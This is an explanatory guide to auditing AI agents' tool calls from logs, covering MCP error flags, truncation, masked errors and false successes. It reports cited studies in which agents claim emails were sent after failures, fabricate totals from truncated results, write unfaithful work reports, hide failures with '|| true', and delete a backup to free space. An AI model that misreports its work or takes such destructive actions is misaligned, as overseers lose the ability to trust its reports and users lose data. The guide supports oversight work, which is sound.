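# When a tool's reported result differs from the change it made: judging AI agents' work from logged tool responses

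## What a tool response is and how it can differ from the change made

An AI agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example by querying a database, sending an email, editing a file, or paying out a refund. It does this by calling tools, which are named operations that other programs offer. After each call, the program that ran the tool returns a message, called the tool response, about what it did or found. Calls and responses make up much of the log of an agent's work, and a person who reviews the work afterwards often has little other evidence.

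A tool response is a report from one program, often about what happened inside another. The report may be true, but the actual contents of the database, mailbox or payment account (the system state) do not change to match it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript of a test (the complete record of what the agent wrote and received) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. A reviewer with a log is trying to determine the outcome from the transcript.

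### From request to response

To use a tool, the model writes a request containing the tool's name and the arguments to run it with. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The harness, which is the software around the model, extracts the request from the model's output and sends it to a tool server, the program that carries it out. The tool server acts on another system, such as a customer database, and writes the response. The harness adds the response to the conversation, the model reads it, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

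Many harnesses and tool servers communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs tool calls, defines the form of requests and responses. A request carries an identifying number, a tool name and arguments. The response carries the same number, some content and, in the standard's example, a flag named `isError`. In that example, the request calls `get_weather` for New York, and the response contains a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies, with `isError` set to false. The server supplies both the temperature and the flag, and the exchange gives the harness no independent way to check either.

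The chain often has more links. A company may place a gateway between its harnesses and its tool servers, a relay that can record every call and response. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* describes one that also converts existing services into MCP tools. Behind the tool server there may be a wrapper (code that fits an older service to the agent's format) and then the service's API, the set of requests it accepts from other programs. Any of these links can lose or alter information before the response reaches the agent. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, audited 15 scientific databases and tools that agents reach through a collection called ToolUniverse. They confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but the information was incomplete or altered, with no warning. They traced 52 of these to the API and 25 to the wrapper.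 Because they built their test cases around suspected faults, the 91 cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

The harness is best placed to record the conversation. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full history stays with the host, the application that contains the harness, and each server receives only what it needs. The harness can therefore log every call in order, next to the user's instructions, but it can't observe what a server did to the target. The tool server can record its own interactions with the target but has little information about the rest of the job. Its record may also be sparse or missing. Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging* describes a tool server whose operator must turn logging on. Each successful call then produces one line with the tool's name and arguments and another with "OK", the duration and the number of items. Model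 Context Protocol recommends that clients log tool use for audit but doesn't require it.

Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search and code execution, run on the model provider's machines. The application usually receives the call and its result together, after the tool has finished. The application can store this record, but it did not run the tool.

The target may also keep records, such as a payment provider's ledger or a mail system's delivery log. These matter most to a reviewer who doubts a tool response, because they can supply an independent record, meaning evidence of the change that did not pass through the tool server.

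### Five calls

Suppose a company gives an agent some billing work. The agent makes five calls, and the next morning a reviewer opens the log.

| Call | What the agent requested | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query the records of 500 customers | Customer records, no error |
| 2 | Update the price for all of them in one batch | Success |
| 3 | Email each of them a notice | Accepted |
| 4 | Refund one customer $2,000 | Timeout |
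| 5 | Relabel a support ticket | Success |

Four of the calls returned responses that look like success. For the fifth, the refund, the harness timed out before any response arrived. The log does not yet show that any of the four actions succeeded or that the refund failed.

### When a response settles the matter

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, a test of software that checks the target before repeating a call, write a tool call as four things:

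(a, r, S, S′)

Here a is the action the agent sent, r is the response it got, S is the true state of the system before the action, and S′ is the true state afterwards. They call a tool atomic when

r ≡ (S → S′)

which means that the response faithfully encodes the change from S to S′. The action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. For a reviewer, then, a response is reliable when r settles what happened between S and S′.

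One way to apply the definition is to count the states S′ that are consistent with the logged response r. In the refund example, the customer had no refund before the call. If the call times out, the customer may have either $2,000 or nothing afterwards. Both states are consistent with r, so the outcome is ambiguous.

In the price update, each of the 500 prices either changed or did not, so there are 2^500 possible results. If the server returns "success" only after confirming that all 500 rows changed, only one of those results is consistent with the response. If it returns "success" whenever the batch arrived in the right format, all of them are, including the one in which no price changed. The log would look the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know the server's rule for returning "success" to interpret it, and the log seldom contains that rule.

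A response can also clearly indicate the wrong S′. A false success is a response that reports success when the server made only part of the requested change or none of it. This is worse for the reviewer than a timeout, which shows that something needs checking. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) draws the same contrast from the agent's side: an agent can see a timeout and work around it, but when a stored error page or a negative price arrives in the expected format, the agent takes it as fact.

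A query is not supposed to change anything, so S′ should equal S, and r should contain the part of S that the agent asked for. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately cut short the results that some agents received. One agent added up the half of the rows that reached it and gave total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000.00, when the right answer was $48,750. In the billing job, if the first call returned an incomplete list of customers, the price update and the emails could work for everyone on the list and still miss the others.

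S is the state when the action reaches the system, which may differ from what the agent last saw. Another agent or an employee may have edited the support ticket in between. Mansoor and colleagues count such conflicts among the ways real tools depart from their definition.

### Two paths that can part

A tool's response can differ from the change it made because the effect and the report travel by separate paths. Mansoor and colleagues call these the effect channel, through which an action changes the world, and the response channel, through which the agent receives a report of the change. A fault in one need not affect the other.

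*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes the same problem on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The network returned an acknowledgement for each message it delivered, but this was little help to applications because it didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Plenty could go wrong between delivery and action, and only the target application could report whether it had done what was asked. The "accepted" returned for the 500 emails may likewise show only that the request was delivered.

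Their remedy for copying a file between two computers is to read the copy back from the destination's disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and compare it with the original's. This is a state check, which examines the system itself instead of the message about it. They also give an example of what happens without one. A network at M.I.T. verified data on every hop between relay computers, and programmers assumed the whole transfer was reliable. One relay had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes roughly once in every million while copying data internally, where no checksum protected it, so the checks on each hop could all pass even when the file was corrupted. Over time the fault damaged source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

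For an agent's tool calls, the two paths part in these ways:

- The target rejects the change, and a layer in between swallows the error and returns something that looks normal (a masked error).
- The server makes only some of the changes (a partial write) or ignores part of the request (a silent drop), and answers as if it had done everything.
- The target makes the change, but the response gets lost or arrives after the harness has stopped waiting.
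- The server responds before the change takes effect, or before anyone who looks at the target can see it.
- A dishonest server, run by an attacker or by an operator with something to hide, returns whatever suits that person.
- Some layer cuts the response before the model or the reviewer reads it, and what remains looks whole.
- In the reverse case, the response reports a failure although the target made the change, as when a payment server completes a refund and then crashes while preparing the receipt.

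Several of these have occurred outside the laboratory. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) classifies five of 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system in daily use as "error swallowing and dilution", in which a layer absorbs an error or removes information about its cause. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) uses the term "silent no-op" for an extreme form of the ignored request, in which a tool returns success without changing anything, and links it to bug reports in which an agent repeated the same click at least four times. Singh and colleagues illustrate the cut response with an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records".

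These faults leave different traces in the log. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) distinguishes signalled failures, such as timeouts or explicit errors, from unsignalled ones, which keep a success-like status while the content is empty, corrupted or cut short. A reviewer can find signalled failures by searching the log, but unsignalled ones are mixed in with the successes. Even when a failure is signalled, the change may have been made. An agent that takes the refund's timeout for a failure and tries again may pay the customer twice, for a total of $4,000.

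### Errors that belong to the agent

An agent can also misreport a true response. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of agent records for testing whether auditors can spot unsafe steps, describes an email tool that returns a sending failure and an agent that tells the user the email was sent. Here r is correct, and the log alone is enough to expose the mistake. Such mistakes are common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote about their own work and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. That is a good reason to read the tool responses as well as the agent's summary. But this method checks reports only against the records. If the price update returned a false "success" and the agent repeated it,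 the check would find no error because the report would match the log.

An agent can also request the wrong change, which the tool then carries out correctly. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks for a comparison of hotels and an agent that books one. In the database trials of *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), agents told to free space dropped the backup because it was the easiest space to reclaim. A response confirming the deletion would have been accurate. If the billing agent had sent the $2,000 to the wrong customer, the payment provider's ledger would have matched the agent's request, and a reviewer could have found the mistake only by checking the user's original instructions.

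## Establish what the log recorded and what was cut from it

The billing job's log may hold less than the tool servers sent, and less than the agent read. Software along the way shortens long responses, removes private data, or keeps only a status and a duration. Before judging whether a response is true, the reviewer should find out at what point along the way the log recorded it and what is missing.

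### Gateway, harness and transcript

Most logs of an agent's work come from a gateway, the harness or the transcript. The harness usually exports its log to a monitoring system. The transcript holds tool responses as the model received them, after any shortening.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Calls that pass through it, the caller's identity, and responses before the harness shortens them | Direct connections, shell commands, and what the model finally read |
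| Harness log | Every call the harness makes, with status and duration | Response text, unless someone turned it on, and the actions of any script the agent starts |
| Transcript | The text the model received | Text removed before the model read it, and older responses that the harness has since cleared |

Comparing the gateway's copy of a response with the transcript's copy can show where information disappeared. If an error line appears only in the gateway's copy, the agent never received it. If it appears in both, the agent received it and ignored it.

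Gateways differ in how much they log. According to *Audit Every Tool Call Your Agents Make to MCP Servers* (martyn, 2026), Zuplo's gateway logs each tool call with the caller's identity, the destination server and one of seven outcomes, such as success, denied or partial. It never logs request bodies, so that a company can send the log elsewhere without exposing its secrets. For the price update, such a log could show who called the update tool and that the call succeeded, but not which customers or prices were in the request.

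A gateway also has no record of calls that go around it. When an agent connects directly to another company's MCP server, martyn points out, the only record is whatever that company chooses to keep. This can happen unintentionally. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a server that a user adds is by default private to that user and loads in a single project, as Anthropic explains, so an administrator may not know that it exists. An agent can also reach a payment API through a shell command, which an MCP gateway doesn't handle. To find such calls, the reviewer can look for calls in the harness log that are missing from the gateway's log. Claude Code's log helps a little because its entry for an MCP call includes the server's configuration scope.

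The tool server may hold another copy. Sentry's *MCP observability* describes monitoring software that records the inputs, outputs, duration and errors of each call at the server. A reviewer can easily match that copy to the harness's if the two share an identifier. *mcp* (2026), a software package for recording MCP traffic, puts one in a field of the request so that records from both sides join into a single trace. Without an identifier, the reviewer has to match calls by tool name and time, which is unreliable when an agent has made hundreds of similar calls within a minute.

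### What a log keeps by default

Many logs contain no response text unless someone asked for it. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for AI applications that cover model calls, tool calls and MCP. Each operation is recorded as a span, which has a start, an end and some attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the span for a document search to include the operation's name, and an error type if it ended in an error. The query and the documents found are "Opt-In", so they aren't logged by default. Chat history, which includes tool responses, and the results of MCP tool calls are also opt-in. An older OpenTelemetry text, *Semantic conventions for generative AI events*, lists privacy and the size of the data among the reasons for not recording such content by default.

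These conventions may change. Greptime (2026) found no public timeline for making them stable, and TrueFoundry still described them as in development in August 2026. Two products that follow OpenTelemetry may therefore use different names for the same fact, or record different facts.

Claude Code's logs also omit the text of tool inputs and outputs by default, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. Anthropic says that with logging on and no other settings changed, each completed call produces an event that records the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, the sizes of the input and result, and a category of error if it failed.

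A response's logged size can show what the missing text could have contained, though it doesn't prove anything about the database. If the event for the price update gives a result of 31 bytes, the response was too short to list 500 customers, so it can't have confirmed each change separately. If a customer record takes about 200 bytes, a complete response to the first query would need around 100,000 bytes, and a logged size of 20,000 would suggest that only about 100 records arrived.

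Claude Code can log more, with some gaps. The log has no output text for a call that raises an error, although a separate setting stores the error message. It includes text from MCP tools only from version 2.1.283 on. Claude Code also shortens any single argument value longer than 512 characters and limits the whole set of arguments to about 4,000. If each of the 500 price changes takes 30 characters, the request is 15,000 characters long and the log shows little more than a quarter of it. The reviewer could then miss a wrong price that was in the agent's request.

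Redaction removes other evidence. Claude Code hides the user's prompts by default, and without them a reviewer can't compare a refund with the instruction that led to it. In its records of model requests, it also substitutes "custom" for the names of user-configured MCP servers.

A gap in the log also doesn't prove that the agent made no calls. Some companies use a script to supply Claude Code with the login details for their monitoring system. If the script fails, the monitoring system receives nothing until the script works again. A code repository can switch off event export unless an administrator's settings prevent it. A call that someone rejected leaves a decision event but no result event. Because Claude Code doesn't pass its logging settings to the programs it starts, a script that sends 500 emails may appear as a single shell command.

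The fullest option saves each request to the model, uncut, in a file on disk. Each request contains the conversation so far, so the file preserves the tool responses as the model received them. This option is also off by default, and it can't restore text that a tool server or wrapper removed earlier.

### How software shortens a response

A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time (its context window), and long tool outputs fill it quickly. So harnesses and the libraries around them shorten outputs in several ways, often more than one in the same session.

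The simplest way to shorten a tool's output is to count its characters or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads, about four characters each in English) and drop everything over a limit. Software differs in which part it keeps. A sample harness from Vercel keeps only the end of a shell command's output and adds a line giving the number of characters shown. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* describes long shell output as "middle-truncated", so Claude Code keeps both ends.

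The Vercel sample can also lose text because it passes on only the command's standard output, and many programs write error messages to a separate stream. Unless the environment merges the two streams, the model receives "(no output)" when a command fails and prints only an error. The marker for long output doesn't appear, because the output wasn't too long.

Other software saves the full output to a file and gives the model a shorter version. ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management*, the guide to a library that connects tools to models, lists the steps for a result over the limit:

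1. The library stores the full result in a private directory, if the developer enabled storage.
2. It shortens the result.
3. It adds a header with the original size and, where a stored copy exists, an identifier for it.
4. It returns the shortened result to the model.

Storage is off by default. When it is off, the header shows how much is missing, but nobody can recover the missing part. If a file exists, the reviewer should check whether the agent later opened it. If the transcript contains a preview and no later read of the file, the agent worked from the preview.

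A harness can also have a second model summarize a long output and give the agent the summary. The second model selects lines by importance rather than position, so an error that appears once among thousands of routine lines may be kept because it is unusual or dropped as minor. The summary can also introduce mistakes, whereas a shortened output consists of the tool's words. A reviewer should therefore treat the summary as the second model's account of the response. If the log stores only the summary, the reviewer can't tell the tool's errors from the second model's.

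Clearing removes tool responses that the agent has already read. When the conversation grows long, the harness replaces old responses with a short placeholder to free space. The agent read the full customer list when it arrived, but the list is no longer in its context when it writes the final report. Because the list appears in an earlier model request but not in the last one, a reviewer who saved only the last request may conclude that the agent never received it.

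Compaction goes further and replaces much of the conversation with a summary, from which the agent continues. Claude Code makes a separate model request to do this, which Anthropic labels "compact" in the log. The label helps explain claims that no nearby response supports. If the billing agent emailed the customers, compacted the conversation, and then reported that everyone had been notified, it wrote the report from a summary of the "accepted" response. The response's original wording is in a request from before the compaction, if someone saved the request bodies.

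### An error in the missing middle

Suppose a tool runs a long batch job that prints 120,000 characters, and the harness cuts this to 30,000 by keeping the first 15,000 and the last 15,000. Somewhere in the output is one error line of 80 characters, equally likely to start at any point where it fits. There are 119,921 such points. The line survives whole if it starts at one of 14,921 points in the first part or 14,921 in the last, so its chance of surviving is

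2 × 14,921 / 119,921 ≈ 0.249

or about one in four. If the job ends by printing "done", that word always survives, because it is in the last 15,000 characters. Three times in four, then, the model receives a normal beginning and a "done" at the end, with the error gone.

Reading such an output teaches the reviewer less than it seems to. Say that one job in five contains an error line like this. If the whole output showed no error, the reviewer could rule one out. If only the two ends show none, the probability of an error falls from 20% to

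(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.16

so the clean-looking text has hardly changed the odds. More errors improve the chance of seeing one. With five lines scattered independently, at least one survives about 76% of the time. Errors from a single cause often come together, though, and a cluster is likely to survive or disappear as a group.

Keeping both ends of the output is reasonable for a program that stops at its first error, since the error will be near the end. It works badly for a job that continues past failures, such as sending 500 emails one at a time, because the lines for failed items can be anywhere. A harness that kept only the first 30,000 characters would be no better at preserving a random error line, but it would also lose the "done", so a reader might ask whether the job had finished.

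### Limits in current products

Claude Code limits MCP responses to 25,000 tokens by default. Xpoz's *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code* quotes the error for a response of 25,013 tokens. The error includes both numbers and a suggestion to request smaller pages, so a reader is unlikely to mistake it for a complete result. Anthropic also describes saving oversized MCP results to disk, and since version 2.1.91 a server's author can raise the limit for a particular tool up to 500,000 characters.

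The monitoring log has a separate limit of 61,440 characters by default. Claude Code marks the cut and, for the tool output in its traces, records the original length. A 25,000-token response in English is roughly 100,000 characters long, so it could reach the model whole but lose nearly 40% of its text in the monitoring log. A reviewer may therefore find no error in the log even though the agent saw one.

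In Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, the limit depends on the version and the user's settings. *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (Vaughan, 2026) describes earlier versions as applying a single token cap to every tool call in a session, including shell commands and MCP responses. Version 0.152.0 added separate caps for individual MCP tools, because a code search may need 80,000 tokens while a list of 40 chat channels needs very few. Because the limit varies, the reviewer needs the configuration file as it stood on the day of the session.

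Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, does not publish its exact limits on MCP tool output, according to the thread *What's the MCP tool output threshold in Cursor?* on the product's forum.

A reviewer can measure an undocumented limit with a harmless test tool that returns 20,000 numbered lines. The line numbers that reach the transcript show which part of the output the harness keeps and how much, and the text around the gap shows whether the harness marks the cut. These limits change between versions, so the test is worth repeating after each update.

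### From a capped list to a claim of completeness

Cuts also happen before a response reaches the harness, and those are harder to find because the harness has no fuller version to compare with the response. In their ToolUniverse audit, published in September 2026, Singh and colleagues looked for such cuts in biology databases that agents use through APIs and wrappers. An AI agent read manuals, API documentation, release notes and bug reports for a random sample of 63 databases and tools, and listed places where the website, the API and the wrapper seemed to disagree. The researchers turned each suspected fault into a query for a second agent, but didn't ask that agent to judge whether its results were complete. If the first run showed the fault, they ran four more queries, with different inputs where possible. Otherwise they ran two more.

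An AI model judged each run first. Two authors then checked 15 of the tools by hand, 198 test cases in all, repeating the calls through the API and through the agent. About 85% of the 91 failures they confirmed came from the API or the wrapper. Missing data or fields were the most common problem.

Failures made up 46% of the cases tested, which the authors warn is not a typical rate. In one passage, the paper describes selecting the 15 tools at random, but in another it describes choosing tools whose documentation pointed to faults worth testing. The audit is therefore better evidence of where information can be lost than of how often that happens.

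One of its cases shows how a cap on search results can lead to a false claim. EMDB, a database of structures studied by electron microscopy, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search through the tool returns at most 1,000. If an agent asks for every entry matching a broad term, the API returns 1,000 well-formed entries and the wrapper passes them on as a success. The agent then counts them and reports 1,000 as the number of matches in the database, which may be too low by tens of thousands. In another case, an agent misjudged whether it had all the results from a European register of clinical trials because the register returns them in pages.

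Simple arithmetic helps here. Let N be the number of records that match, c the cap and n the number returned. If the cap is the only thing limiting the list, then

n = min(N, c)

When n is smaller than c, the list is complete and N = n. When n equals c, N could be c or any larger number. For example, if a tool with a cap of 1,000 returns 993 records, the list is complete, but if it returns 1,000, there may be more. If the reviewer doesn't know the cap, a round number of records, such as 100 or 1,000, is a reason to look it up.

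The billing job, which covered 500 customers, has this problem. If that number came from the company's own accounts, a response with 500 records matches what the company expected. If it came from the response itself, such a round number may be the most records the customer tool returns at a time. In that case, if the company has 730 customers, the job left out 230 of them.

Counting records doesn't reveal missing fields. Singh and colleagues found that the API for BV-BRC, a database of bacteria and viruses, returned measures of a genome's quality, but the wrapper removed them. The agent received the right number of genomes but couldn't tell which were good. The wrapper for ClinicalTrials.gov returned a success with an empty list of outcomes where the website shows "No Results Posted". From the response alone, a reader can't tell whether the trial had posted no results or the tool had failed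 to fetch them.

### Before reading the first response

These checks come before any judgement about an individual call:

- Identify the place of recording. A caller's identity next to the name of an upstream server suggests a gateway, and a list of durations and sizes suggests a harness log. If the tool response sits between two messages from the model, the source is probably a transcript.
- List every cap on the path in order, from the API's page size to the wrapper, the harness and the log. Use the versions and settings from the day of the session, because today's defaults may differ.
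- Find out how each layer marks a cut, then search the log for those marks. If a layer leaves none, compare the length of each long response with that layer's cap.
- Ask whether anyone kept the full output, where it is and when it will be deleted. Some copies sit in temporary directories that may not last until the review.

If no full copy exists, running the tool again is only a partial substitute. A new query for the billing customers returns those in the database today, who may not be the ones the agent received. For changes that matter, such as the 500 prices, the reviewer should examine the database itself.

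## Read the error signal and find masked failures

Once the reviewer knows how much of a response survived, they can check whether it reports a failure. Searching for the word "error" isn't enough, because a tool call can fail at four layers, and a failure at an inner layer often arrives inside a message that looks successful. A dashboard may show only one of these layers. Apollo GraphQL's *Error Handling*, the documentation for a server that connects agents to GraphQL APIs, describes a metric that marks a call as failed when MCP's `isError` flag is true. That metric wouldn't count a failure described only in the text of a response.

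### Four layers of one response

The billing agent's last call relabels a support ticket. The call could fail in transport, in the protocol, in the tool, or only in the content of the result.

The transport layer carries messages between computers. When a harness reaches a tool server over the web, each reply has an HTTP status, a number in which 200 means OK and anything from 400 up is an error. If the harness's login has expired, the log entry might look like this:

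```json
{"http_status": 401, "body": null}
```

On Apollo GraphQL's server, such a status means that the request never reached the tool. Elsewhere the reviewer can't assume this, because a relay can time out and return a 504 while the server behind it is still working. Some tool servers run on the same machine as the harness and exchange messages without HTTP, so their logs have no HTTP status.

The protocol layer uses JSON-RPC, a simple message format for calling functions in another program. A JSON-RPC response contains either a `result` or an `error`. If the agent asks for a tool that doesn't exist, it should get an `error`:

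```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 5,
 "error": {"code": -32602, "message": "Unknown tool: relabel_tickets"}}
```

At the tool layer, the request was valid but the tool couldn't do what the agent asked. The message now has a `result`, with the failure flagged inside it:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 5,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Ticket 8841 is locked"}],
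            "isError": true}}
```

This message normally arrives with HTTP status 200, so neither outer layer shows an error. The `resultType` field can also mislead. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines "complete" to mean that the request completed successfully, but the standard's own example of a failed tool call has the same value. Anyone who counts successes by searching a log for "complete" will therefore include failed calls. The other core value, "input_required", means that the server needs more information before it can finish.

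The innermost layer is the text or data itself:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 5,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Could not relabel: ticket 8841 is locked"}],
            "isError": false}}
```

Here every machine-readable signal indicates success, and the ticket still has its old label. Only someone who reads the sentence will find out.

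### MCP's rules for errors

Model Context Protocol dates the current version of its standard 28 July 2026. That version has two kinds of error for tool calls:

| | Protocol error | Tool execution error |
|---|---|---|
| Form | JSON-RPC `error` | `result` with `isError` set to true |
| Covers | Unknown tools, malformed requests, server errors | API failures, invalid input, broken business rules |
| Should the client pass it to the model? | It may | It should |

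The split exists because a model can often correct a bad date but can seldom repair a malformed message. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the guide to its TypeScript library, the model never sees a protocol error. An error that appears in the gateway log but not in the transcript may therefore be a protocol error.

Apollo GraphQL advises clients to treat any JSON-RPC `error` as a sign that the tool did not run. That may hold for its own server, but it isn't a safe general rule, because the Model Context Protocol also reports server errors this way, and a server can fail after making a change.

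An `error` in the log may not come from the server. When a request takes too long, the library inside the harness can raise a timeout and record it in the same JSON-RPC format. Model Context Protocol has no standard codes for these local errors. Under the protocol, developers should make them distinguishable from errors sent by the server, but not every developer will have done so. For the $2,000 refund, the log could show an error with a code and a message even though the payment server never sent one. If the gateway has no matching message, the error probably came from the harness.

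The division between the two kinds of error changed in 2025. The standard had listed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors and "invalid input data" as tool execution errors, so developers had to guess which category applied. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), published on the protocol's official site as SEP-1303, proposed treating both as tool execution errors.

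It argued that a model can correct a mistake only if it receives an explanation of what went wrong. In the proposal's example, a model tries to book a flight for 12 December 2024, which is in the past. Under the old practice, the client gets "Invalid params", and the model, which gets nothing useful, tries another past date. fredericbarthelet reported that the code editor Cursor typically sent the same failing request three times. Under the new rule, the model receives today's date and the requirement that the flight date be in the future, and it picks a date in 2025. Model Context Protocol (2025) adopted the change in its version of 25 November 2025 and listed it as minor.

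The same mistake can therefore look different from one log to the next. According to Zuplo's *Troubleshooting the MCP Server Handler*, a bad argument produces a result flagged `isError` if the client uses the November 2025 version or later, and JSON-RPC error -32602 if it uses an older one. In both cases, the HTTP status is 200 and the tool doesn't run. A search of old and new logs has to cover both forms. A team that counts only `isError` flags might also see failures jump after a client update, even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

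### What the flag leaves out

`isError` can show the reviewer that a tool failed, but not whether it changed anything first. Suppose the email tool sends 312 of the 500 notices and then loses its connection to the mail system. It returns `isError: true` and "Connection lost", the same response it would return if it had sent none.

Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, examined how much a program can learn from a failed result alone. He sent ten public MCP servers requests that were bound to fail, such as calls to nonexistent tools, and collected 21 failures. Eight came back as protocol errors and ten as flagged results. The other three were what he calls success-shaped errors, where only the text reveals the problem, so a program that reads only the fields would miss them. The error codes were also vague, since -32602 covered both unknown tools (five failures)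 and invalid arguments (three).

The text was more helpful about causes, and Mehan could identify the cause from it in 19 of the 21 cases. But none of the 21 results showed whether the failed call had any side effects or was safe to send again, and the standard has no field for either.

The sample is small, Mehan did all the coding himself, and he chose harmless failures on purpose. A call to a tool that doesn't exist can't change much, so those servers had little to report. His study leaves out timeouts and half-finished changes, where the information would matter most. The finding about missing fields in the standard is firmer, because they affect every server that relies on the standard alone.

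When a GraphQL API returns some data along with some errors, Apollo GraphQL's server sets `isError` to true and passes on both, so the flag doesn't prove that nothing changed. If one operation asked for two changes and only one succeeded, the reviewer may be able to tell from the data which one it was.

An explicit error is also a reason to check whether the agent finished the rest of the job, because agents often stop when they get one. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examined 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Nearly all gave a cause, and 949 also included a next step, often one that only a human developer could take. Xu and Wu then gave such messages to five OpenAI models that could act only through tools. When a login had expired, the models completed 82% of tasks if the message gave only the cause, but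 45% if it also included an instruction to run a terminal command, even though they had a login tool that would have fixed the problem. GPT-6 Astra's completion rate dropped from 75% to 6%.

A reviewer who finds an error halfway through a log should check whether the agent retried the failed step. If it did, the reviewer should also check whether the failed call had already changed something. Xu and Wu built their rate-limit tests so that the rejected call had changed nothing, which made a retry harmless. In a real log, a call that returned an error may still have made a change.

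### Exit codes and pipelines

Many agents also run shell commands, which have an older error signal, the exit code. By convention, 0 means success, but a nonzero code doesn't always mean failure. For example, `grep`, which searches text, returns 1 when it finds no match. Like `isError`, the exit code doesn't show what the command changed before it stopped.

Pipelines can hide a failure completely. A pipeline sends the output of one command into another, as in this line, which an agent might use to keep a long output short:

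```bash
python send_notices.py | tail -n 5
```

By default, the shell returns the exit code of the last command in a pipeline. If the script crashes after 312 emails, `tail` still prints the last five lines it received and exits with 0, so the log shows a successful command. In Bash, the `pipefail` setting makes the pipeline return a failure if any command in it fails. A reviewer who finds a pipe in a logged command should check whether `pipefail` was set. If it wasn't, the 0 shows only that `tail` succeeded.

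An agent can also mask a failure by adding `|| true` to a command, which makes the exit code 0 even when the command fails, or by joining two commands with a semicolon, which returns only the second command's exit code.

### How failures get masked

Masking in MCP servers often begins with error handling that looks careful. The TypeScript library turns any exception that a tool's code throws into a result with `isError: true`, with one exception for a special login request. The programmer gets the correct flag by doing nothing. This code takes that away:

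```ts
try {
  await relabel(ticketId, label);
  return { content: [{ type: "text", text: "Ticket relabelled" }] };
} catch (e) {
  return { content: [{ type: "text", text: "Could not relabel: " + e.message }] };
}
```

The `catch` block intercepts the exception before the library can flag it, and returns an ordinary result. Deleting the `try` and `catch` would let the library flag the exception. The reviewer can find such cases in a log by searching unflagged results for phrases like "could not", "failed", "denied" and "exception". Tools that change things are a good place to start, because their responses tend to be short. Searching the text of customer tickets will produce many false matches, because customers often write in to report that something failed.

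The code above never sets `isError`, even when it fails, and a missing flag counts as success. Model Context Protocol's *CallToolResult implements ResultInterface*, a page of the PHP library's reference, gives false as the default. Clients must also read a missing `resultType` as "complete", so that older servers keep working. The TypeScript guide's own examples leave the flag out of successful results, so a missing flag isn't suspicious by itself. But if a monitoring system fills in the default before storing the entry, the reviewer can't tell whether the server set the flag to false or left it out.

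Empty results can also hide an error. In an example from *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial APIs used as agent tools, a caller searches a database of people for the job title `vice_president`. The service uses a different term for that job, so it returns zero people with HTTP status 200 and no error, as if no vice presidents matched the search. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bug in a note-taking tool, which found links written as `part-of` but returned nothing for `part_of`, although matching notes existed.

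In the billing job, a query for customers with status "active" would return an empty list if the database used "current" instead. An agent could then update no prices and still get an accurate "success". A quick test is to run the query again with a nonsense status. If that also returns an empty list and no error, the service doesn't reject invalid statuses, so the first empty list is weak evidence that there were no active customers.

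Some wrappers return "ok" whether or not the call succeeded. For example, JavaScript's `fetch` function doesn't throw an exception when a service replies with status 500, so a wrapper that only checks for exceptions will continue to its last line and return "ok". Such responses tend to be identical from one call to the next and to contain nothing that only the target could have supplied, such as a new record number.

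The tool's history can help here. If a service really fails in 1% of calls, and failures are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in 500 calls is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

so a tool with 500 straight successes is either more reliable than that or isn't reporting its failures. The reviewer can decide between the two by sending a harmless request that must fail, such as relabelling a ticket that doesn't exist.

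A retry layer can also hide earlier attempts. Suppose software between the tool server and the payment provider repeats any refund that gets no reply. The first attempt pays the customer, but the reply gets lost. The provider refuses the second attempt because it has already refunded that purchase. If the retry layer returns only the last reply, the log shows a refused refund even though the customer has the money. With emails, both attempts might succeed, and the log would show only one "accepted" for each notice that was sent twice.

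The logged duration sometimes reveals a hidden retry. If a call that normally takes one second took 31, and the retry layer waits 30 seconds for a reply, there was probably an earlier attempt. The retry layer's own log, if it has one, should show what came back the first time.

### Failures reported after the work was done

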